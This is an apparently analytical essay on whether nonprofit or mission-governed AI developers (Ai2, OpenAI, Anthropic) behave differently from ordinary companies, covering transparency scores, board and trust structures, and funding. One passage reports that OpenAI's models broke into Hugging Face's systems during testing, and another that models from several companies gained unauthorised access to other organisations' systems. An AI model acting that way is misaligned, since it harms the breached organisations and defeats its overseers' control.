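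The broader claim that companies neglect public needs has some support. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* cites a 2020 study which found that private-sector AI researchers concentrated on methods needing large amounts of data and computing power, at the expense of ethical questions and applications such as health care. But the study predates today's models, and Brookings was comparing companies with universities. There are also large exceptions, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The company made predictions for about 200 million proteins free to use, a contribution to biology that few nonprofits of any kind have matched.

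### What customers pay for

Companies help far more people than nonprofits do with everyday tasks, such as writing a letter or a line of code. Wan and colleagues cite a Microsoft estimate that AI gained 1.2 billion users in three years. Most of those users would not know how to use a file of model weights. Ai2 offers an online demonstration, and its smaller models can run on a laptop, but its releases are mainly for people who build or study AI.

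How customers pay can affect what a company builds. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee costs the company a little more with every question, so the company wants them to renew but gains nothing from a needlessly long conversation. A company that sells advertising can show more advertisements in a longer conversation, and it also has a reason to steer people towards its advertisers' products. A business customer that pays for each token may tolerate neither padding nor steering, since it can count the tokens and compare suppliers. A company worried about its reputation might resist these incentives. A nonprofit funded by grants avoids these pressures, but it also lacks the quick warning that a company gets when customers cancel.

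Having many users also makes some research possible. Anthropic has analysed a million conversations to learn what people use Claude for, and OpenAI has published information about the mental health of people who use ChatGPT. Ai2 can show researchers what Olmo was trained on, but a developer cannot see how people use a model that they run on their own computers.

The big companies also test their own models for danger. Four of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues examined, including Anthropic and OpenAI, evaluated a model's risks before release and published the results at launch. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM reported how well their safeguards worked. Of the four, only IBM published enough for an outsider to repeat the risk tests, so the public has to rely largely on the other three developers' own accounts.

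### What they disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic comparison of what AI companies tell the public. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions since 2023. The latest, from December 2025, has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover how the company made its flagship model, including the data, computing power and energy it used. Thirty cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

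Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to take part. Seven submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports for six more from public information, with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost 10 points. A high score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into the exercise.

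| Company | Score out of 100 | Main customers | Flagship model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Businesses | Open |
| Writer | 72 | Businesses | Closed |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Businesses | Open |
| Anthropic | 46 | Businesses and consumers | Closed |
| Google | 41 | Businesses and consumers | Closed |
| Amazon | 39 | Businesses | Closed |
| OpenAI | 35 | Businesses and consumers | Closed |
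| DeepSeek | 32 | Businesses and consumers | Open |
| Meta | 31 | Consumers | Open |
| Alibaba | 26 | Businesses and consumers | Open |
| Mistral | 18 | Businesses and consumers | Closed |
| Midjourney | 14 | Consumers | Closed |
| xAI | 14 | Businesses and consumers | Closed |

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. The fall is partly due to harder questions, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. But companies were also less willing to help, with 30% of those approached agreeing to submit reports, compared with 74% in 2024.

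Companies disclosed least about their training data. Eight of the 13 did not give its size, the languages or subjects it covered, or any way for outsiders to see or reproduce it. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion. No company said how much of its test material also appeared in its training data, which anyone can investigate for Olmo.

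The index cannot show that nonprofits are more open, because it includes none. Wan and colleagues excluded them on the grounds that their practices "naturally differ" from those of profit-seeking companies, which is what a comparison would have to establish. Olmo 3 would probably do well on the indicators about data and code, but it might do much worse on those about use after release, where a developer can earn points for usage statistics and reports of misuse. Ai2 cannot see most of what people do with a downloaded model, so it has less to report, however willing it is.

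The index is more useful for showing how widely companies differ from one another. Companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, those that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged about 23. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, and so wants to know what went into it. IBM appeals to this concern in its advertising by warning that some other models learned from pirated data. With only 13 companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs could account for much of the pattern, and Amazon sells to businesses but scored lower than Google. Even so, the profit motive itself can't easily explain an 81-point gap between two for-profit companies.

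### Is the legal form responsible?

The nonprofits may be open because they have little to lose. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 chips. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, excluding the research that led up to it. Ai2 (2025) reports that Olmo 3's predecessor became the first fully open model to outperform GPT-4o mini in March 2025, eight months after OpenAI released that small model. Ai2 isn't harmed when a rival copies Olmo's recipe, but OpenAI could lose customers if a rival copied the recipe for its best model.

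Differences among the companies support this explanation. Wan and colleagues found that the companies whose models had probably used the most computing power were the most secretive about it. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, revealed considerably less on average about how they built their models than the other eight companies. It is unknown whether a nonprofit developing the most advanced models would be more open, because nonprofits have rarely developed them. Brookings calculates that industry produced 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. The nearest precedent is OpenAI, which held back GPT-2 while it was still wholly a nonprofit, though it cited the risk of misuse rather than competition.

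Scale does not fully explain these differences, however. Midjourney and Mistral are much smaller than Google, yet both scored zero on the 34 indicators about how they built their models. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Ai2's Olmo 3 32B are similar in size and ability, but only Ai2, the nonprofit, published its training data. This is about the fairest comparison available, but Alibaba also sells larger models and cloud computing, so its training recipe may be worth more to it than Ai2's is to Ai2.

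Companies can also be open about their methods, and they can have good commercial reasons to publish. Nvidia releases the weights of its Nemotron models along with the training recipes and much of the data. It makes most of its money from chips, so it gains when more people can train and run models, no matter who developed them. IBM earned all 34 points for how it built its model, and it was the only company in the index to release code that lets other people train and run its model.

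Ai2 publishes for a different reason than IBM and Nvidia do. Openness helps the two companies sell something else, and they could drop it if it stopped helping. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions of the index, Meta had the highest score in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. Ai2's funders pay it to publish, and it has continued to do so from Olmo 2 through Olmo 3 to Olmicro. This is a reason to expect Ai2 to stay open longer, but its funders could also change their minds, and a few years of releases are not enough to prove that it will.

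These objections apply less to the choice of problems. Google could build a speech model for te reo Māori or publish 1,707 half-trained models far more easily than a small nonprofit could, but neither would bring in much revenue. A rich company can still take on such work, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold, but it has to justify the cost to people who expect a return, whereas a nonprofit can make the work its main purpose.

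Commercial developers' advantages in reaching the public and studying how people use AI are due more to scale than to being for-profit. A nonprofit with as much computing power could run a popular chatbot and analyse its conversations, but it would then have something valuable to protect and might find it harder to publish everything.

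## Do OpenAI's and Anthropic's mission structures restrain them?

OpenAI and Anthropic need customers and investors as much as any other company, but each has given power over its board to a body with a public mission. Such a body restrains the company only if it sometimes makes the company give up something profitable. OpenAI's nonprofit used its power openly in 2023 and had to back down within days. Anthropic's trust has not yet faced an open conflict.

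### The chief executive the board could not dismiss

When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped what each investor could earn, with everything above the cap going to the nonprofit. Under a cap of 20 times the investment, for example, an investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $200 million. The nonprofit's board managed the company directly and had to put the mission ahead of profit. The nonprofit also kept the right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), the human-level AI that OpenAI hoped to build. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI.

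In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took Altman back (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). The directors who had worried most about safety lost their seats. Prominent safety researchers later left to start rival companies.

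The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make 770 people stay. The staff could have continued the same work at Microsoft, an ordinary company, leaving the nonprofit in control of an organisation with almost no employees. Fan and Nguyen, in a law review article on the governance of AI companies, trace the conflict to the pairing of a nonprofit with a for-profit company. Staff with a claim on future profits stood to gain financially from Altman's return, as the theory of amoral drift would predict, though many may simply have trusted him more than the board.

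The dispute over Altman's dismissal was only partly about mission and money. Safety was only one of the reported reasons, and former directors testified in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them, which could get a chief executive fired at any company. Still, a board that cannot make a dismissal last has little else to threaten a chief executive with.

### How the plan to end nonprofit control failed

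In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate its nonprofit from its business. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a charity working on health care, education and science, with no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder. In May 2025, after outside pressure, the nonprofit's chairman announced that it would keep control, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026). The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed a revised restructuring that October. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, compares the old structure with the plan and the outcome.

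| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Manages it directly | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and can veto safety decisions |
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety veto |
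| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Yes | Almost none | Yes, over the nonprofit's powers and 20 specific conditions |

The nonprofit was responsible for guarding OpenAI's mission but had been ready to give up control, and state officials preserved the mission's place in the structure. They could do so because a charity held the powers that OpenAI wanted to remove. Musk's xAI had no charity above it, so it faced no such obstacle when it dropped its benefit corporation status in 2024. The state intervention is the best evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit origins have restrained it, although the public still lost the profits above the caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI.

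### What the settlement requires

The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17% a year. The Foundation's 26% stake implied that the company was worth $500 billion, so the target is about $5 trillion if OpenAI issues no new shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better. The Foundation's directors cannot keep the money, but they may care a great deal about the charity it could fund, and they also oversee whether a model is safe to release.

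Only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint the company's directors, but with two-thirds of all votes, other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow the shareholdings of October 2025, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about 90% of the shares it does not own, including Microsoft's. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. Other shareholders are therefore unlikely to take over the board this way, though the threat of a vote might make directors more careful not to annoy them.

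The company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. The attorneys general defined those issues to include everything decided by the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

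Shareholders' interests count in any decision that falls outside "safety and security", so it matters how broadly that phrase is read. Not For Private Gain points out that the mission-only duty does not explicitly cover lobbying, where a company's interests and the public's can differ sharply. OpenAI has not published its own interpretation of the phrase, nor has it released the September 2024 document that apparently contains the fullest description of the committee's powers.

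Members of one of the Foundation's committees must also be available to meet the attorneys general twice a year, and the company's senior executives must be available every quarter. The company had to adopt the OpenAI Charter as its guiding principles. The Charter includes a promise to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain does not consider it legally binding.

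### The safety committee in practice

Most of what the public knows about the committee's work comes from Musk's failed lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes testimony from Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that it had met no pushback.

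This shows that the committee does more than approve whatever it is given. Each delay probably put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since its rivals were releasing models too. But neither the dates of the delays nor the reasons for them are public, and the committee existed before the settlement, so the settlement may not have caused them. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked it to give up much. Kolter also had a reason to present his committee as effective.

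In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI learned that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face made the attack public. Weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests they were running and had advised that there was no need to stop.

That advice is the kind of safety decision the settlement requires OpenAI to make with only the mission in mind. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings, or whether it would have stopped the tests if it had known. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation. The power to halt a release would not have prevented the harm, because OpenAI was still testing the unreleased model when it happened. To prevent it, the committee would have needed to follow the laboratory's work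 from week to week.

It may not have the people to do that. Its members are part-time directors. The Foundation has hired staff for its grants and general operations, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive of its own in September 2026. OpenAI must supply the resources and staff that the Foundation reasonably needs, so a lack of staff would be easier to fix than a lack of legal power.

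Every director of the OpenAI Foundation except Kolter also sits on the company's board. The Foundation can dismiss company directors, but the directors who sit on both boards would have to dismiss themselves or a close colleague. They must attend annual training on their different duties to the two boards, but training does not give the Foundation a separate group of people with an independent view. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards after the restructuring, also run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

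The settlement gave OpenAI a year, until late October 2026, to name a second director who would serve only the Foundation. OpenAI had not done so by September. It had also not yet issued its first annual report on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to cover what the committee knew about the Hugging Face incident and whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

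### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic could plan its structure before it had much to lose. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) starts from the problem of externalities. Anthropic expected the trust to focus on extreme risks rather than everyday business, for example by giving managers good reason to test future models for catastrophic dangers instead of trying to launch first. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by outside lawyers who helped design the trust, traces it to the founders' belief that AI might soon become immensely powerful.

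Anthropic's trustees have a weaker duty on safety than OpenAI's directors. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' returns when making safety decisions. Anthropic's trustees must see that the company "responsibly balances" those returns with the public's interests, which allows the company to accept a little more danger for a large enough profit.

The trust also acts indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's October 2026 filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic must notify them before certain major steps, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described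 the trust as able to block important decisions. If the trustees' main power is to choose directors, they would have to rely on those directors to block such decisions.

Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose their own successors. Of the first five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, remained in October 2026. Those who had left included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists Shah's colleagues as Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant.

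The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The same description fits the directors in the trust's seats, who are Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. These directors know how to run or question a very large company, but they would probably depend on Anthropic's own researchers to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

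The trust has also been slow to use its main power. It gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026, but one of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. The vacancy left the trust's directors without a majority, since three of the six remaining directors owed their seats to other shareholders. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

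### What the November listing changed

Anthropic tells investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the board. For one of those seats, the trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee. If the committee refuses the trust's choice, Anthropic's employees decide by vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting. Employees can also decide if the trust tries to remove that director without giving a cause and the committee objects. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

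Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq usually requires such a committee to be independent but exempts controlled companies. According to KSL, Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls the board. The trust's supposed control therefore allows a senior executive to help reject one of the trust's choices.

Anthropic's staff could plausibly vote for the founders over the trust. OpenAI's employees backed their chief executive against a mission-driven board in 2023, and Anthropic's staff would also have a financial interest in any dispute over a profitable product. They might equally side with the trust, since many of them may have joined because of the company's stated concern for safety. Either way, the design reflects the fact that a board can do little without the staff.

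Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. The company called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct mistakes. In early October 2026, loops could find no such override in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

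The listing may have moved this power from investors to the founders. The seven founders now hold 50.1% of the general vote through a single special share, which belongs to a company they own. Unless the override counts votes differently, no majority can use it without the founders, and they would need only some of the ordinary shareholders to join them.

Anthropic's seven founders keep these votes even if they give away most of their wealth, as all of them have promised to do. If most of the founders cannot agree, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The founders lose these votes once the number of them at the company has stayed below three for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a new majority of shareholders could not replace every elected director at once.

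Special founder shares are common. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's trust is unusual. Founder control protects Anthropic's mission from impatient shareholders only while the founders want to pursue it. If the founders want to launch a dangerous model, the trust has to stop them.

Suppliers could also put pressure on Anthropic. After the offering, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, in shares with no general vote. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the listing, and five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, points out that suppliers' contracts give them some of the influence their shares lack, including a say over when Anthropic can draw on promised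 financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner adds that this does not show any supplier has used those rights to press for particular decisions.

### Google as the comparison

Google is a useful baseline because it is a frontier developer with no special mission structure. Nobody outside the company has a legal right to enforce its promise to benefit humanity.

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
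|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors? | Shareholders | The Foundation | The trust, for up to four of seven, and shareholders, with the founders holding a majority of votes |
| What must directors weigh on safety? | Shareholders' interests, within the law | Only the mission | Shareholders' returns, the people affected and the mission |
| Who can go to court over the mission? | Nobody | Attorneys general, and shareholders with a large enough stake | Shareholders with a large enough stake |

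On disclosure, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do not behave noticeably better than Google, which suggests that their mission structures do not make a great difference there. Google scored between the two in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Both told the public more than Google about how well their safeguards worked, but so did IBM, which has no such structure.

Serious accidents have happened at companies with different legal structures. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which is an ordinary company, have all gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. These accidents are too few to establish a rate for each kind of company, but they are evidence against the idea that a mission structure prevents such failures by itself.

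### Can three companies prove the point?

Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compared the three companies' structures with their conduct and concluded that financial interests prevail over the mission at all of them. She could also compare OpenAI over time, because its structure has changed twice. She argues that frontier AI is so expensive that a developer must keep raising money, and that a company that depends on investors finds it hard to put the mission first when doing so would cost them money.

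OpenAI's history supports this most clearly. It brought in investors when it needed computing power, reinstated its chief executive when the staff threatened to leave, and later gave up the profit caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. None of these changes strengthened the nonprofit, and each made the company easier to finance or run as a business.

There is less evidence about Anthropic, because its trust has had a majority for under a year and much of its work is private. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a promise not to slow down alone, since Anthropic wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. He also reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to speed up its own AI research. Competition and the cost of computing power can push a company to move faster even when its shareholders have almost no say.

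In *Coming Soon*, a short summary that appeared before the full study, Lévesque (2026) makes two claims. The weaker one is that corporate structure alone does not force an AI company to honour its mission. One clear failure is enough to show this, and OpenAI in 2023 comes close to being one. The stronger claim is that these structures cannot withstand financial pressure. Evidence from three companies cannot establish this, because it is a prediction about every such structure, including ones nobody has tried yet.

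The choice of companies also favours her conclusion. She studied the leaders of an industry where leading requires enormous capital. A developer that turned down money whenever it threatened the mission would probably have fallen behind and never entered the comparison. The comparison would then include only companies that had compromised, even if some structures worked very well.

Google is an imperfect comparison for a different reason. Its advertising revenue pays for its AI research, while OpenAI and Anthropic have had to raise money from outsiders. If the two mission-led companies behave no better than Google, their structures may have no effect, or they may only be offsetting the pressure of a greater need for cash. Telling these explanations apart would require an ordinary company as short of money as OpenAI, or a mission-led one as rich as Google.

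Restraint is also harder to observe than its absence, because launches are public and decisions to wait often leave no record. The two delays at OpenAI became public only because a former co-founder sued and Kolter had to testify. If those delays cost OpenAI sales, they are also small exceptions to Lévesque's finding. There may have been similar delays at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but finding out whether mission directors cause more of them would require much better records.

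Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund. Giving this money away is different from turning down a profitable launch, because the fund may do a great deal of good without changing what Anthropic builds or when it releases its products.

Lévesque expects public listings to weaken the incentive to put mission ahead of profit, but also to give shareholder activists new options. At Anthropic, activists would struggle to win a vote against the founders. They might do better with securities law, which requires a listed company to be truthful with investors. If Anthropic misleads shareholders about its safety work, they can sue without proving that the company struck the wrong balance between profit and the public interest.

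### To whom do the mission directors answer?

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, makes almost the opposite complaint. In a 2026 paper that Gioino describes, he and Idan Reiter argue that people appointed to protect a company's mission can do great damage to investors, and possibly to the mission itself, because nobody can easily remove them.

His example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and choose its own members. In 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever gave the partner the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the board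 had tried to prevent.

Gioino reports that Unilever lost between $20 billion and $26 billion of market value in the months after the announcement. The dispute may explain only some of that loss, because share prices move for many reasons and ice cream was only part of Unilever's business. The permanent licence is stronger evidence for Fried's argument, because the directors' action led directly to the result they least wanted.

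Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors who dismissed Altman thought he could not be trusted to run a safe company, but he returned and they left. Fried argues that the 2025 restructuring left the Foundation's directors hardly more constrained than their predecessors. He expects no drastic action from the present board, which he says Altman selected, but thinks a structure meant to last decades should not depend on who sits on the board.

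However, the mission directors lost in both cases. If they had really answered to nobody, Ben & Jerry's board would have kept its ban and OpenAI would have a different chief executive. Their opponents could not easily vote them out, but found other ways to get around their decisions. These defeats fit Lévesque's view that money prevails and Fried's view that mission directors are dangerous equally well. The two differ mainly in that Fried counts investors' losses as a serious cost, while Lévesque is concerned with the public.

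Fried prefers the safeguard he saw at Anthropic in June 2026, which let a large majority of investors end the trust and remove its directors. He expected trustees to back down before investors went that far, and so to push the company only moderately towards its mission. This is reassuring for investors, but it makes the trust less able to stop a very profitable but dangerous model, because investors would have the most reason to override the trust in that case. Since the listing, the founders probably decide whether the override is used, which makes the safeguard less useful to investors too.

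Mission directors could instead answer to someone who represents the public. OpenAI's directors do to a limited extent, because two attorneys general can act if the Foundation neglects its duty. Delaware gives its attorney general no power to sue Anthropic for departing from its stated public benefit. OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and Fried would not be surprised if it asked the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 terms to attract investors. OpenAI would have to give them 21 days' notice before any transaction that narrowed the Foundation's rights.

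## Can a nonprofit afford to build advanced models?

OpenAI and Anthropic took on investors largely because computing power is expensive. The nonprofit Ai2 has no investors to push it away from its mission, but it has to pay for its training runs mostly with grants and donations. In 2026 it lost its chief executive and much of the team behind its Olmo language models, partly because of the cost of competing with companies.

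### What happened at Ai2

Ali Farhadi, a computer vision researcher who had led Ai2 since July 2023, left in March 2026. Bill Hilf, the chair of Ai2's board, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the frontier, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of charitable money.

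Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi, along with Ai2's former chief operating officer and two of its leading researchers. One of them, Hanna Hajishirzi, had co-led the Olmo project and helped lead the research programme that the NSF and Nvidia fund. GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* later counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. Microsoft wanted to rely less on OpenAI's models, and the group from Ai2 knew how to train good models cheaply.

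Ai2 called this "a small number of departures". The ten people who left were only about 5% of its staff of roughly 200, but they included many of those who knew most about training a large model. Donors had paid to develop skills that a company now uses. However, the public still has Olmo's code and data, and Farhadi, Hajishirzi and the third researcher, Ranjay Krishna, expected to keep their posts at the University of Washington.

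A change in Ai2's funding also played a part, people with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire. Ai2's main funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, had been contributing to its overall yearly budget. These people said that the fund was moving to a system in which Ai2 would submit proposals, and that it would probably favour practical applications over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund didn't dispute the move to proposals in their reply, but said that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its broader strategies.

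A laboratory with a general budget can decide for itself what to try next, but under a proposal system the funder chooses among the laboratory's ideas. A wildlife-tracking tool is easier to describe in advance than a training project that may fail several times before it works. The change to proposals mattered little for 2026, because Ai2 already had the money for everything it had planned that year. It matters more for later years. The fund's chief executive, Lynda Stuart, left in May without a public explanation.

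Ai2 has nevertheless kept training Olmo models from scratch. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, had returned as its research lead by May 2026. In Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), Beltagy lists "scaled pretraining" among the team's plans, meaning larger versions of the first and usually most expensive stage of training. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes new training software behind "the next generation of Olmo". The software can train mixture-of-experts models with around a trillion weights, about 30 times as many as the largest Olmo 3. Such models save computing by using only some of their weights for each word.

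A nonprofit may have the software to train such a model but not the money. The five Olmicro models, which Ai2 released in November, have at most 2.7 billion weights, and Ai2 had not released its next large Olmo by early December.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the later stages of Olmo's training, which teach a model to follow instructions and reason, has also left Ai2. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that it was clear after Olmo 3 that changes were coming. He never got another big project of this kind started. Lambert thinks fully open methods for these later stages are about as far behind the companies' methods as they have ever been, and that the gap is growing.

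### How large is the gap?

The NSF and Nvidia are giving Ai2 $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year. Anthropic's filing, which Lévesque cites, shows revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's costs were therefore about $34.5 billion, or $126 million a day, so Ai2's five-year funding would cover them for about 29 hours.

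| Source of money | Amount | Days of Anthropic's costs it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| NSF and Nvidia programme at Ai2, all five years | $152 million | 1.2 |
| Canadian and German funding for LawZero | Up to C$300 million (roughly US$215 million) | 1.7 |
| OpenAI Foundation's planned spending in 2026 | $1 billion | 8 |
| Everything the Fund for Science and Technology owns | $3.1 billion | 25 |

The comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending, because Anthropic also has to sell its models and run them for paying customers, while Ai2 has no large chatbot business to support. But even if only a tenth of Anthropic's costs went on research, the money for the five-year programme would pay for only 12 days of that research.

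Thirty million dollars a year is still enough to build useful models. The final training of the larger Olmo 3 model cost about $2.75 million, excluding earlier experiments. Ai2 estimates that such experiments sometimes take up 82% of the effort of training. If that was true of Olmo 3, the whole project used about $15 million of computing. The programme could then pay for two such projects a year, but it also has to support work on images, video and agents, so the real number is lower.

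Revenue from customers now covers most of Anthropic's costs, and it covered 96% of them in those nine months. A nonprofit can sell subscriptions too, but it must first pay for a model good enough to attract customers. Anthropic had raised more than $30 billion from investors by September 2025, according to figures Lévesque cites. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so it would have to borrow, and few lenders would risk billions on a laboratory with no sales.

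Companies can also offer researchers better tools. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and Chandar (2026) cite an OpenAI estimate that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day worked by the company's median researcher. Staff at the leading companies can use unreleased models that are months ahead of anything the public can buy. A nonprofit can rent only the public models, so a researcher who moves to a company may get more done as well as earn more. Frazier and Chandar, who chose to stay at universities, worry that society will lose the independent experts it needs to govern AI.

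### What the funders want

Ai2's main funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, has limited money and other causes to support. It plans to give away at least $500 million over four years across bioscience, the environment and AI, according to GeekWire. Paul Allen's sister Jody chairs the fund and also sits on Ai2's board. This is proper, since the fund exists to carry out her brother's wishes, but it means that a few people can decide whether Ai2 focuses on language models or wildlife. Researchers who depend on Olmo have no vote in that decision.

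The fund will probably have much more to give in future. Paul Allen directed that the proceeds from selling his sports teams go to philanthropy. The Portland Trail Blazers basketball team is selling for a reported $4.25 billion, and ESPN expects the Seattle Seahawks football team to sell for more than $9 billion. Even if all of that went to Ai2, it would cover Anthropic's costs for only about three and a half months. A funder could reasonably decide that the money would do more good in climate science or medicine, where a nonprofit can be useful without outspending a technology company.

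Companies that give to nonprofits have their own commercial interests. Nvidia, which sells chips and benefits when more people train models, is providing $77 million of the $152 million for Ai2's programme. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had also donated computing resources for its research.

Support from a chipmaker such as Nvidia could make it awkward for a nonprofit to publish research that hurts chip sales. Ai2's record so far is somewhat reassuring. The programme that Nvidia supports produced Olmo Hybrid, a model design that in some cases needs only about half as much training data as its predecessor to perform as well. But cheaper training may lead people to train more models, so this research does not necessarily conflict with Nvidia's interests. A study that recommended limits on how much computing power developers can buy would be a harder test.

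Google's support is smaller and more specific. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company is giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in credits for its cloud service. Ai2 will use them to turn NeuralGCM, a Google weather model, into an open tool for projecting the climate over the next five to 50 years. Ai2 and Google Cloud had earlier put $10 million each into cancer research. The climate project should produce work of real value to the public, including the model's training code. But Google is paying Ai2 to improve a Google model, and the credits can only buy Google's services. Ai2 might have chosen a different starting point if the money had come without a set purpose.

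Grants can influence a nonprofit without anyone asking it to change its results. Researchers tend to propose what they think a funder will support, and projects that nobody would pay for never start. An outsider would struggle to detect this influence, because each project that goes ahead may be sound.

### LawZero and its governments

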